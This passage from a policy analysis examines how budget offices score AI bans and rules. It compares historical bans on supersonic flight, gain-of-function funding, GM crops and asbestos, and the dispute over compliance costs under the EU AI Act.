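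Under this reasoning, two AI bills with similar effects on developers could have very different mandate statements. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to have a charter to build or sell advanced systems. This would impose a new mandate, because companies do not need a charter today. But if the law gave applicants no presumption of approval, a later bill that made charters much harder to get might impose no mandate.

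### The same ban before and after launch

Suppose the makers of the dosing system plan to launch it in January 2027, and five million patients would be using it by the end of 2028. As before, each patient yields $50 a year in profit for the makers and gets $100 in value beyond the price. Congress could ban the system in late 2026, before it goes on sale, or wait until the start of 2029. If CBO used the same approach as it did for cloning, the two scores would look like this.

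| | Ban before launch | Ban after two years of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Patients using the system | None | 5 million |
| Makers' net income at the time | None | $250 million a year |
| Likely mandate finding | "Minimal" costs | Costs above the threshold |
| Value lost in 2029 | $750 million | $750 million |

The threshold will have risen a little with inflation by 2029, but probably not to $250 million. Both bans lose the same value in 2029, but the earlier one also loses the value the system would have provided in 2027 and 2028. The score leaves out that additional loss, as well as any deaths the earlier ban would prevent in those years. The earlier ban therefore gets the lower score even though it takes more away from patients and makers, and in general, the earlier a ban comes, the lower its score.

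Part of the saving from acting before launch is real. By 2029, hospitals would have reorganized their work around the system, and makers would have built factories or hired staff to support it. A ban at that point would waste some of that investment and force hospitals to change back. A score that reflected only these avoided costs would be correct, but this score also treats the product's future value as zero.

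CBO has a good defense, because under the mandates law Congress asked it to estimate the direct costs of complying with a bill, not the bill's effect on everyone's welfare. Those costs show members who would have to pay. CBO reviews hundreds of bills a year, sometimes in a few days, and a forecast of the price, sales and profits of a product that does not exist would be easy to dispute. The score also leaves out the harm that a ban prevents, and the finding of "minimal costs" was never meant to show that the cloning ban was worth having.

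That defense explains why CBO would ignore the patients' losses better than it explains ignoring the makers'. Net income forgone because of a ban depends on what the makers would have earned without it, and the law covers the first five years in which the mandate applies. If a company had announced a launch date and signed contracts with hospitals, CBO could include the expected profits without changing its definition. Present activity was a convenient baseline in the cloning case, where CBO had no such plans to use, but it would be a poor one for an AI system that its developer is about to release.

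### When CBO gives no figure

CBO can also report that it cannot determine whether a mandate's cost would exceed the threshold. CBO's *Private-Sector Mandates in Federal Legislation* reviewed nearly 9,000 legislative proposals from 1996 to about 2012 and found that 16% contained private-sector mandates. Of those, 59% had costs below the threshold, 25% had costs above it, and 16%, or roughly 230 proposals, had costs that CBO could not determine. The undetermined share varies from year to year. In 2013 it was about 8%, or four of the 53 bills with private-sector mandates, according to CBO (2014).

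The usual reason is that the bill leaves the details to an agency. Until the agency has written its regulations, CBO does not know how many companies they will cover or what those companies will have to do. Many AI bills are written this way. The Sanders-Casar bill, for example, would leave a new department to set the rules for advanced systems, and the charter requirement could mean anything from some paperwork to the loss of a company's main product.

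Missing data can have the same effect. The children's privacy bill would require websites and apps to notify a parent before moving a young user's data abroad. CBO could not determine the cost of these notices. It counted more than 200 million websites and mobile apps worldwide, but information about where they store data and their users' ages is proprietary. Similarly, AI developers hold most of the data on who uses their systems and for what.

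For an AI capability that nobody has sold, "cannot determine" would often be a fairer finding than "minimal". Members of Congress would then know that the cost might be large, but they would have no number to compare with the agency's spending. In a debate, they may treat the $12 million or $200 million that CBO can estimate as the whole cost of the bill.

Some restrictions may never get a mandate statement. The mandates law exempts provisions that are necessary for national security or implement international treaties, and both are plausible grounds for an AI ban. A ban that a member adds on the floor, after the committee has finished with the bill, can also escape review.

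### AI companions for minors

The Senate's GUARD Act, S. 3062, would restrict a product that already has users. It would bar AI companies from letting children use AI companions and require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, and formally reported it with an amendment on May 11 (U.S. Congress, 2026).

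CBO does not appear to have published an estimate for S. 3062. The matching House bill is H.R. 8623, the U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). Searching by name is harder because a different bill, H.R. 2978, is also called the GUARD Act.

The closest guide is the Kids Off Social Media Act, S. 278, which CBO (2025) scored after a Senate committee approved it. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's prohibitions, and schools would have to block social media on their networks to get discounted broadband. *KOSMA's "Low Cost" Is a High Price for Speech*, a critique from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, gives CBO's figure as $4 million over five years. CBO found that the costs to platforms would be "small". According to NetChoice, CBO reasoned that platforms already did what the bill required. NetChoice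 objected that letting users click a box to say they are 13 is very different from facing penalties for getting their age wrong.

NetChoice is a party to the dispute, but the objection is valid, though limited. The baseline should include what platforms already do, and any stricter checks they would adopt to avoid penalties are a cost of the law. That cost depends on how much checking courts and regulators would demand, which was hard to know in advance.

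A score of S. 3062 would raise the same issue. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in April that companies such as Character.AI were already limiting minors' access to companion chatbots. If CBO expected most companies to do so without a law, the ban itself would cost them little, and most of the remaining cost would come from verifying users' ages. If many companies would otherwise keep serving minors, the subscription income those companies would lose should count as net income forgone.

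Lost advertising income might not count toward the score. In its estimate for the children's privacy bill, CBO wrote that lost advertising revenue is not a direct cost of complying with a mandate. This appears to conflict with its practice of counting income lost to a ban. The two may be consistent if the test is what a bill prohibits. The privacy bill would stop companies from collecting data for advertising, which would then reduce their advertising revenue, whereas a sales ban directly prohibits earning the income. CBO does not give this explanation in the estimate. If it is the right one, two chatbots with the same users and profits could add different amounts to the score, depending on whether they sold subscriptions or advertisements.

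### State and British estimates

State estimates can be narrower. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) published a fiscal note in July on HB 26-1263, which sets rules for chatbots from January 2027, including age estimation, suicide protocols and annual reports. The note forecasts no change in state revenue or spending and a minimal increase in workload. Its summary table covers the state's budget and staff, but not what chatbot companies would spend to estimate their users' ages. A law on frontier AI could cost a state more if it set up an office to review developers' safety plans, but a table like Colorado's would still leave out the developers' costs.

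Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has no equivalent of the American mandate statement, so the cost of an AI ban to companies would appear only in the sponsoring department's impact assessment. This avoids confusing that cost with the cost to the government, but a reader who wants both has to consult two documents.

### AI in the economic baseline

A restriction on AI could also affect the federal budget by slowing the economy, which would lower tax receipts. CBO's projections already include some growth from AI. The summary of its February 2026 outlook lists faster productivity growth from wider adoption of generative AI among the factors shaping the economy over the next decade, but gives no figure (CBO 2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) cites the full outlook for an increase of 0.1 percentage point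 a year over the coming decade in the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) in the nonfarm business sector. The American Enterprise Institute reports the same number. CBO may have added it recently, since its previous outlook did not highlight generative AI as a factor in the economy, according to *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller 2026).

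An extra tenth of a percentage point of growth each year accumulates. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points a year would raise GDP by about 5% after a decade, so 0.1 would raise it by roughly 1%. CBO's deficit projections imply a GDP of about $46 trillion in 2036. One percent of that is $460 billion, and at CBO's projected revenue share of 17.8%, the government would collect about $80 billion of it that year. Gaudette and Moller, of the think tank Third Way, used another forecaster's faster productivity growth and estimated that AI could reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035.

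The revenue lost from a ban on all generative AI could be thousands of times the cost of the ten employees in the Chip Security Act score. An ordinary estimate would still omit this loss, because CBO normally assumes that a bill leaves the overall size of the economy unchanged. Its estimate for the Chip Security Act makes no adjustment for growth. Congress can ask for a separate analysis of a major bill's economic effects, and a broad AI ban would be a good candidate for one.

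Such an analysis might still find little effect if the ban covered only capabilities that nobody had deployed. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes a passage of the outlook in which CBO attributed the expected gains to "generative AI applications currently in production". CBO thought their effects would be gradual because businesses take years to adopt them. It completed the economic forecast in early December 2025, so "currently" means about a year ago. CBO acknowledged that AI might also speed up the development of new products, but a ban on systems more capable than those of late 2025 would remove little or nothing from the growth it had projected. To estimate what such a ban would cost the treasury, CBO would first have to add the benefits of the banned systems to its baseline.

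## Learning from earlier bans on new technologies

The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the human cloning ban was low because few people were doing what it would prohibit. No one estimated in advance the benefits that people would give up under three other early restrictions: the American ban on supersonic flight over land, the American pause on funding certain experiments with dangerous viruses, and the European halt on approving genetically modified crops. Enough time has passed to see what happened after each one.

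Before the United States banned asbestos in 1989, regulators estimated the costs and the deaths avoided for each product. But asbestos had already been in use for a century, unlike an AI capability that has not been deployed. The case is useful here because it shows how courts treat thin evidence for a ban.

All four cases are famous, partly because people still argue about them, so they can't show how often bans go wrong.

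### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months to see how residents would react. By the end, about a quarter of those interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Officials therefore knew a good deal about the harm but much less about the benefits, because Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971 and the British-French Concorde did not carry paying passengers until 1976.

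The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the FAA acted on public opinion surveys about noise. The agency does not appear to have estimated what the ban would cost passengers, airlines or manufacturers. It had no general duty to do so, because presidents did not begin to require economic assessments of major rules across the government until late 1974.

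The FAA's rule also limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer that got rid of the boom still could not have sold aircraft for supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles. A noise limit would have spared residents the same annoyance and given manufacturers a reason to reduce the boom.

Concorde flew across the Atlantic until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has been in service since. The ban is only part of the reason. Concorde burned a lot of fuel, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, shortly before the ban took effect. The airlines may have expected the ban, though, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970. Nobody can say with much confidence how many supersonic flights Americans would have taken without the ban.

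In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the supersonic flight ban within 180 days. The White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* justifies the order on the grounds that engineering advances have made such flight safe, sustainable and commercially viable. The 180 days ran out in early December 2025, and the FAA proposed a replacement rule on June 30, 2026. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight*, an official summary from July, describes one rule to keep harmful booms from reaching the ground and another to set noise limits for takeoff, landing and cruise. The agency hopes to finish both by mid-2027, which would mean that ending the ban took about two years even with a president pushing for repeal. The FAA is also relying on test flights of NASA's X-59, a research aircraft built to produce a soft thump instead of a boom, so a publicly funded program is producing much of the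 evidence for lifting the ban.

An advance estimate might not have helped. Suppose an analyst in 1973 had known that quiet supersonic airliners would be worth $1 billion a year from 2025 onwards. Those benefits would have been worth about $450 million in 1973 at a 7% discount rate, or $7.4 billion at 3%. The annoyance of millions of people under the flight paths could easily have outweighed the lower figure. A noise limit or an expiry date would have protected the later benefits without anyone having to forecast them.

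### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 accidents came to light at US government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. On October 17, 2014, the government paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) attributes the pause to these incidents.

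Experts disagreed enormously about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that by his calculation a pandemic would start this way less than once in 33 billion years.

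The pause came before any assessment. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to recommend a policy, and the National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the analysis. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the contract, awarded in March 2015, was worth $1.1 million.

Gryphon treated accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. For accidents, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015) describes a plan for a quantitative model of the events that could start an outbreak and their consequences. In such a model, the analyst estimates a probability for each step in a chain of events and multiplies them. For example, a worker tears a glove or spills a sample, the virus infects the worker or leaves the building, the infection spreads beyond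 local control, and some number of people around the world die.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident infects a worker once in every 200 years of laboratory operation, 1% of those infections start a pandemic, and a pandemic kills five million people. That gives 250 expected deaths per laboratory-year. If the true infection rate is ten times lower, the figure is 25. A tenfold error in any of these estimates changes the result tenfold, and several such errors together can produce a disagreement like the one between Fouchier and his critics.

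Gryphon's team found that too little was known about human error in biological laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen. It therefore concentrated on relative risk, the change in risk from working with a modified virus instead of a natural one, as Casagrande (2016) told the NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. This was a sensible way around the missing data, because if a modification makes an infected worker five times as likely to start a pandemic, and nothing else differs, the risk is five times as high whatever the accident rate.

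A ratio can't be weighed against a benefit when the baseline risk is unknown, because five times an unknown number is still unknown. It also depends on which virus is chosen for comparison. A modified strain with an expected toll of 250 deaths adds 50 deaths if the natural strain's expected toll is 200, but 249 if it is one. Almost any modified strain looks safe compared with the 1918 influenza virus, a natural strain that killed tens of millions of people. Casagrande (2016) put the use of that strain as a comparator on the agenda of a National Academies meeting in February 2016.

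Gryphon assessed the benefits qualitatively. According to the NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*, the task was to identify potential benefits and compare them with what other methods might achieve. It is much harder to model how an experiment might save lives than how a torn glove might cause an infection. For the experiment to save lives, other scientists have to use the result, it has to change a vaccine or a surveillance program, and a pandemic of the relevant kind has to occur. There is no frequency data for any of these steps. The clearest benefit Gryphon found was in making vaccine strains grow better, which manufacturers were already doing.

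The government had numbers for part of the risk but only descriptions of the benefits, so nobody could calculate the net benefit. The pause also applied only to federal money, so laboratories abroad or with private funding could continue. Any analysis of the pause itself, as opposed to the research, would have had to estimate how much work moved to those laboratories.

The NSABB's working group had the results of the analysis by November 2015, about 13 months after the pause began, but the pause lasted until December 2017. The government therefore spent most of those three years deciding on a policy after the analysis was done. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review of experiments likely to create a potential pandemic virus. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials rewrote the rules.

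### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

From October 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. It had already approved several, and by 1998 American farmers were growing genetically modified maize and soybeans on millions of hectares. Regulators had found no illness among consumers, but they had little long-term evidence about effects on wild plants and insects. European trust in food regulators was also low after mad cow disease.

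In June 1999, five EU governments declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified organisms until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The approval process stopped, although no European law required it to. A World Trade Organization panel later called this a de facto moratorium and found that it had caused undue delay. Nobody estimated the costs and benefits in advance, and there was no proposal to attach an estimate to. The European Commission did not start its system of impact assessments until 2003. An AI capability could be held up in the same way if approvals never come, and no official document would show the cost.

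The economists Matty Demont, Justus Wesseler and Eric Tollens (2004) later estimated the cost of the halt for sugar beet engineered to tolerate a weedkiller. Approving the beet might do irreversible harm, for instance if its genes spread to wild relatives. Waiting keeps the choice open but gives up the benefits in the meantime. They put those benefits at about €169 million a year and found that the halt was still justified if households valued avoiding the possible irreversible harm at roughly €1 a year each. Their calculation doesn't settle whether the halt was right, but it turns the dispute into a question people can answer, which is whether an average household would pay that much.

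The best-known figures concern Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the delay in introducing the rice in India, where European approvals did not apply, led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over a decade.

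They also calculated that the delay would have been reasonable only if the perceived costs of approving the rice were at least $199 million a year. Their model again included irreversible effects and the arrival of new information, both of which can justify waiting.

The second figure, $199 million a year, is the smallest perceived cost that would explain the government's actions, and nobody necessarily lost that sum. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice opposition cost $2b and 1.4m ‘life years’ over 10 years* wrongly treats ten years of it as money that the opposition cost India. Since 1.4 million life years over a decade is 140,000 a year, the Indian government behaved as if avoiding about $1,400 of perceived cost was worth one lost year of life. Few people would defend that trade if asked directly, though the government may not have believed the estimate of life years.

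Critics had reasons to doubt this estimate. Greenpeace, quoted in Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, objected that the rice had been in development for almost 20 years without reducing vitamin A deficiency. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blamed that on the opposition. Both points have some merit. The first version, from 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a much better one did not appear until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into local varieties, and in 2017 Indian researchers reported that one version gave stunted plants when crossed into a popular variety. If the rice would not have been ready for half of the decade for technical reasons, roughly half of the lost life years were not due to regulation. But strict rules on field trials also slow breeding, so regulation caused some of the technical delay.

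Critics also pointed to vitamin supplements and better diets as alternatives. Wesseler and Zilberman replied in *Golden Rice could help relieve vitamin A deficiency* that these are likely to be expensive. This answers the claim that Golden Rice was unnecessary, but an estimate still has to exclude the people whom supplements would have reached anyway. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, kept their main conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

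The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Few people have eaten the rice, so its effect on health in ordinary use remains largely untested, and the whole estimate depends on that effect.

### Asbestos and the courts

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had extensive evidence on asbestos before banning it, including studies of workers exposed over decades. Its rulemaking took ten years and produced a record of more than 45,000 pages. In July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1997. The EPA's *Asbestos* (1989) estimated that the ban would cost $459 million over 13 years if substitutes became 1% cheaper each year, and $807 million if they did not. It expected the ban to prevent 202 cancer cases, or 148 with later cases discounted at 3% a year. The cost per case prevented was therefore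 between $2.3 million and $5.4 million.

The figures behind the average vary greatly from product to product. The product figures below come from *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban.

| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
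| Pipe | $128–227 million | About 3 | $43–76 million |
| Non-roof and roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | $207–263 million | 32 | $6–8 million |
| Whole rule | $459–807 million | 148–202 | $2.3–5.4 million |

Subtracting the listed products' costs from the total cost leaves roughly $50 million to $100 million for everything else, mainly brakes. Brakes accounted for more than 100 of the lives saved, at perhaps $1 million or less per life. Limiting the ban to brakes would have achieved most of the measured benefit for a small part of the cost.

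EPA counted only cancers, not asbestosis or the cost of treating patients. According to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, EPA could estimate costs and cancer cases for only 31 of the 39 products it considered. It also stopped counting after 13 years and treated later lives saved as an unquantified benefit. The court objected that EPA could not choose a short period and then use the unquantified benefits after it to justify any cost. It held that unquantified benefits may decide a close case but cannot support a ban on their own.

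EPA's most serious omission was its failure to assess alternatives to a ban. It had compared a world with no further regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act with a world without asbestos, and its five options for a ban differed only in their dates. The Act then required the least burdensome adequate measure, so the court wanted to see the costs and benefits of warning labels, workplace controls and partial bans. The court also objected to the baseline, because EPA had refused to compare the ban with workplaces that used the best dust controls already available. This made the ban appear to save more lives than it would have.

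EPA had not assessed the harm from substitutes either. The court wrote that this harm mattered because "a death is a death," whichever product causes it. A study EPA had commissioned raised doubts about the safety of asbestos-free brakes, and the court was most concerned about cars designed for asbestos brakes. If the new brakes stopped those cars less well, extra crashes could cancel out the benefit of fewer cancers. PVC was a likely substitute for asbestos pipe, and EPA was separately estimating that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year. The asbestos pipe ban would have saved about three lives in 13 years.

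EPA's analysis was also weak because it discounted each case from the year of exposure, although the cancers usually appear 20 to 30 years later. The court wanted discounting to start from the year of injury. At 3% a year, that would have reduced the 148 discounted cases to roughly 60 to 80 and raised the average cost per case to between $6 million and $13 million. Counting exposures after the 13 years would have increased the number of cases and lowered the average cost.

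EPA had also banned asbestos products that nobody had invented yet. The ruling on this part of the ban matters most for new technologies, but it got comparatively little attention. The manufacturers argued, reasonably, that no one can calculate the costs and benefits of banning an unknown product. The court upheld this part anyway, because the law covered products that "will" present a risk and because EPA could grant a waiver if a valuable use appeared. The court thus required much less evidence for banning future products than for banning those already on the market. But the hazard of asbestos was already well established, and a court might be less willing to uphold a ban on a new AI capability if its danger were as uncertain as its benefits.

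EPA never again used the original act to ban a chemical already on the market, as Rothschild (2024) recounts. Some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the act's cost-benefit requirements, and people argued for decades about whether Congress should change them. In 2016 Congress removed the least-burdensome test and told EPA not to consider cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable.

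Meanwhile, most of the market disappeared without a ban. American asbestos consumption had already fallen from about 240,000 metric tons in 1984 to less than 85,000 in 1987. By the time the EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main type, raw asbestos consumption was below 0.1% of its peak. Workplace rules, lawsuits and better substitutes probably contributed to the decline. EPA was broadly right in 1989 that substitutes would come, which means its ban would have achieved less over the long run than a forecast based on constant use would suggest.

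The 2024 analysis shows how much the estimated costs and benefits of a ban can shrink when use of the technology would have declined anyway. Eight chemical plants would have to invest about $3 billion to stop using asbestos. Yet EPA estimated that the net effect on them would range from a cost of $7 million a year to a saving of $1 million a year, at a 3% discount rate, because the companies would have converted in the coming decades anyway and the new equipment uses less energy. EPA valued preventing the cancer cases it could quantify at only about $6,000 a year. It also expected cleaner air to bring benefits worth millions of dollars a year, along with other benefits it did not quantify.

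The Biden-era asbestos ban still stands. EPA announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban but changed its mind three weeks later (Borst, 2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the legal challenges because none of the challengers had shown standing to sue, so it did not consider whether the ban was justified (*Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). Two months earlier, the same court had vacated EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Chemical restrictions therefore remain vulnerable in court even under the amended law.

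### How well the cases fit AI

In all four cases, officials had figures only for what had already been observed. They had surveys of people who had heard sonic booms, some data on laboratory accidents and decades of data on asbestos workers, but no figures for quiet airliners or for vaccines that might come out of a virus experiment. Such gaps can also make a ban look less worthwhile than it is. EPA, for example, did not count the lives its asbestos ban would save after 2000.

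The estimates also had little influence on how long the restrictions lasted. The supersonic ban lasted half a century without an estimate, and the gain-of-function pause continued for two years after its assessment was ready.

Four features affect how far a case carries over to AI.

| | Can the harm be undone? | Number of developers | Speed of improvement | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
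| Supersonic flight | Yes; the booms stop with the flights | A handful | Decades per aircraft | Very hard |
| Gain-of-function research | No, once a virus spreads widely | Dozens of laboratories | Years | Possible for skilled teams using published methods |
| Modified crops | Only partly, if genes reach wild plants | A few large companies and some public institutes | Years per variety | Easy for anyone with seed |
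| Asbestos | No; disease appears decades later | Many manufacturers | Slow, while substitutes improved | Easy; it is a mined material |
| Frontier AI | Depends on the harm; published models cannot be recalled | A handful, with many more close behind | Months | Easy with the model's weights, harder without |

The FAA's restriction on supersonic flight is a good comparison for AI thresholds. It used speed as a proxy for noise, much as the Sanders-Casar bill uses computing power as a proxy for dangerous capability, and either proxy can stop tracking the danger. That took decades in aviation, but better algorithms could leave an AI threshold badly out of date within two years. Supersonic flight is a poor comparison for enforcement, however, because airliners can't be built in secret and people on the ground can hear a violation.

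Gain-of-function research is a closer precedent for AI when the worry is a rare catastrophe. Analysts of AI accidents also lack failure rates and are also tempted to report relative risk, for instance by comparing a new model with one already on sale. That comparison has the 1918 problem too, because a new model may add little risk to an old one that was already dangerous. The forgone benefits are less similar, since virus experiments mainly produce knowledge, while a paused AI model might have had millions of paying customers within months.

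The crop halt is the most useful case for studying losses outside the country or region that imposes a restriction, and harm from delay without a formal ban. It also shows that restricted technologies can leak. In 2001 Indian officials discovered farmers in Gujarat growing insect-resistant cotton on thousands of hectares, before the government had approved any such crop. Seeds, like published model weights, are easy to copy and pass on. But a new crop variety takes years to breed and a season to grow, so regulators had far more time to notice than they would with a model that people can download in an afternoon.

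Asbestos differs from AI in almost every technical feature, but the legal test applied to it is a useful comparison. If Congress created an AI regulator and told it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, the regulator would have to estimate the effects of testing, staged release and access limits before it could ban a system already on sale. It would also have to consider what customers would use instead, such as a less safe foreign model. Under a law without that wording, it might have to show much less. When Congress writes a ban into the statute itself, as the Sanders-Casar bill does for superintelligence, courts do not require a cost-benefit analysis.

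## Estimating the cost of complying with AI rules

A regulator who must choose the least burdensome measure that is adequate needs to know what testing, staged release or a ban would cost. Regulators most often estimate compliance cost, which they can do before anyone has deployed the capability because the draft rule lists the work required. An AI proposal may therefore include an estimate of compliance cost even when nobody has estimated the benefits given up or the harm avoided.

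### From minutes to a total

The calculation starts with a single system. The analyst lists the tasks that the rule requires, estimates the hours for each, multiplies them by an hourly wage and adds purchases such as an outside audit. The total is then:

annual cost = companies × systems per company × repetitions per year × (hours × wage + purchases)

European governments call this the Standard Cost Model. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission commissioned the study and took its own cost figures from it.

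One requirement concerns the data used to train a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. Renda and colleagues divided the work into nine tasks. They allowed 1,685 minutes for testing, for example, and 47.5 minutes for disclosing where the data came from and what they contain. The total is 5,180.5 minutes, or 86.3 hours, which costs €2,763 at €32 an hour. (The nine tasks in their table actually add up to eight hours less, a difference of €256.)

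These times came from a German government reference table for office work such as filling in forms, checking data and holding meetings. No AI company had yet complied with the rules, so the times could not be based on observed compliance. They may suit a small company with one product, but 47.5 minutes is implausibly short for documenting the training data of a frontier model.

The cost of compliance can depend more on how often the work recurs than on how long it takes. For record-keeping, Renda and colleagues estimated €1,190 of staff time plus a twentieth of a data officer's job, at €3,200 a year. The Commission listed the total, €4,390, as a fixed cost. But the officer has to be paid every year, so keeping records for five years would cost €17,190.

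### The dispute over the AI Act

The European Commission started from five requirements in its 2021 impact assessment.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because companies test their products anyway |
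| Human oversight | €7,764 | Listed separately, because the user of the system pays |
| All five | €29,277 | |

The three counted items come to roughly €10,000. The Commission subtracted about a third for work that companies would do even without a law, leaving €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, so it put the burden at 4–5% of development cost. It applied that share to a high forecast of €65 billion in European AI investment in 2025, which gave about €3 billion if the law covered every system. The Commission expected only 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, so it lowered the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million. It estimated about another €100 million for outside checks.

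The total cost of compliance depends on the number of AI systems, which nobody had counted. Dividing €65 billion of development spending by €170,000 per system implies about 380,000 systems, each with €7,000 of paperwork. If the average system cost ten times as much to develop but required the same paperwork, there would be a tenth as many systems and the total compliance cost would fall by 90%.

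In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a far larger figure, more than €30 billion by 2025. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) presents it as an estimate based on the Commission's assessment and further analysis.

CEPS, the think tank that led the supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suspected that the Center had multiplied the study's highest compliance rate, 17% of development cost, by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The figures support this. The five requirements together cost 17% of the €170,000 development cost, and 17% of the €182 billion in the higher of the Commission's two market forecasts is €31 billion. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

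| Assumptions | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment (€182 billion) | €31 billion |
| The same, but only 10% of systems are high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| The same, but companies already do much of the work, so the rate is 4% | €730 million |
| The same, with the lower market forecast (€79 billion) | €320 million |

The totals differ about a hundredfold, although every row uses the same estimates of minutes and wages. Most of the difference comes from how many systems the law covers and what companies would have done anyway.

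CEPS was right that the Center should not have applied the cost of high-risk rules to all AI, but its own estimate that 10% of AI would be high-risk was much less secure. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a substitute assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), partly because he thought the Act defined high-risk systems too broadly for 10% to be right. The Center had noted that sectors with high-risk uses make up about 35% of the economy, but CEPS pointed out that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. Neither side had a count of such systems.

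The Center had a stronger argument about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. CEPS estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, far more than the Commission's €7,000. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it "misleading" to count this cost, because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system. This is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software, and an average cost would hide that difference.

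The Center also predicted that the Act would reduce European AI investment by €10.9 billion, or 20%, according to Tech Monitor. That figure can't simply be added to the €31 billion, because a company that cancels a project doesn't pay to make it comply.

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) includes a negative verdict on the first draft, partly because the Commission's own reviewers could not tell whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market. They approved the second draft but still found that it did "not clearly justify the presented cost levels". For an average European company with fewer than ten employees, one system with an outside assessment would cost €9,000 to €14,500, or 13–21% of yearly value added.

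Both sides were forecasting costs up to 2025, but the high-risk rules had not taken effect by then, and they still have not.

### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

In 2021 the European Commission expected technical standards to make complying with the AI Act cheaper. When it proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the standards that companies were supposed to follow still did not exist, and many countries had been late to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission warned that such delays could significantly increase compliance costs.

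The Commission claimed that simpler rules for small and medium-sized companies, including less technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 assessment, in which documents and records made up about 40% of the cost per system. That share implies a total of €40 million to €200 million a year across companies of all sizes. Unless the other simplifications save a lot, either the first estimate was too low or the claimed saving is too high. The Commission also claimed savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure was for a wider package of digital laws, not for the changes to the AI Act alone.

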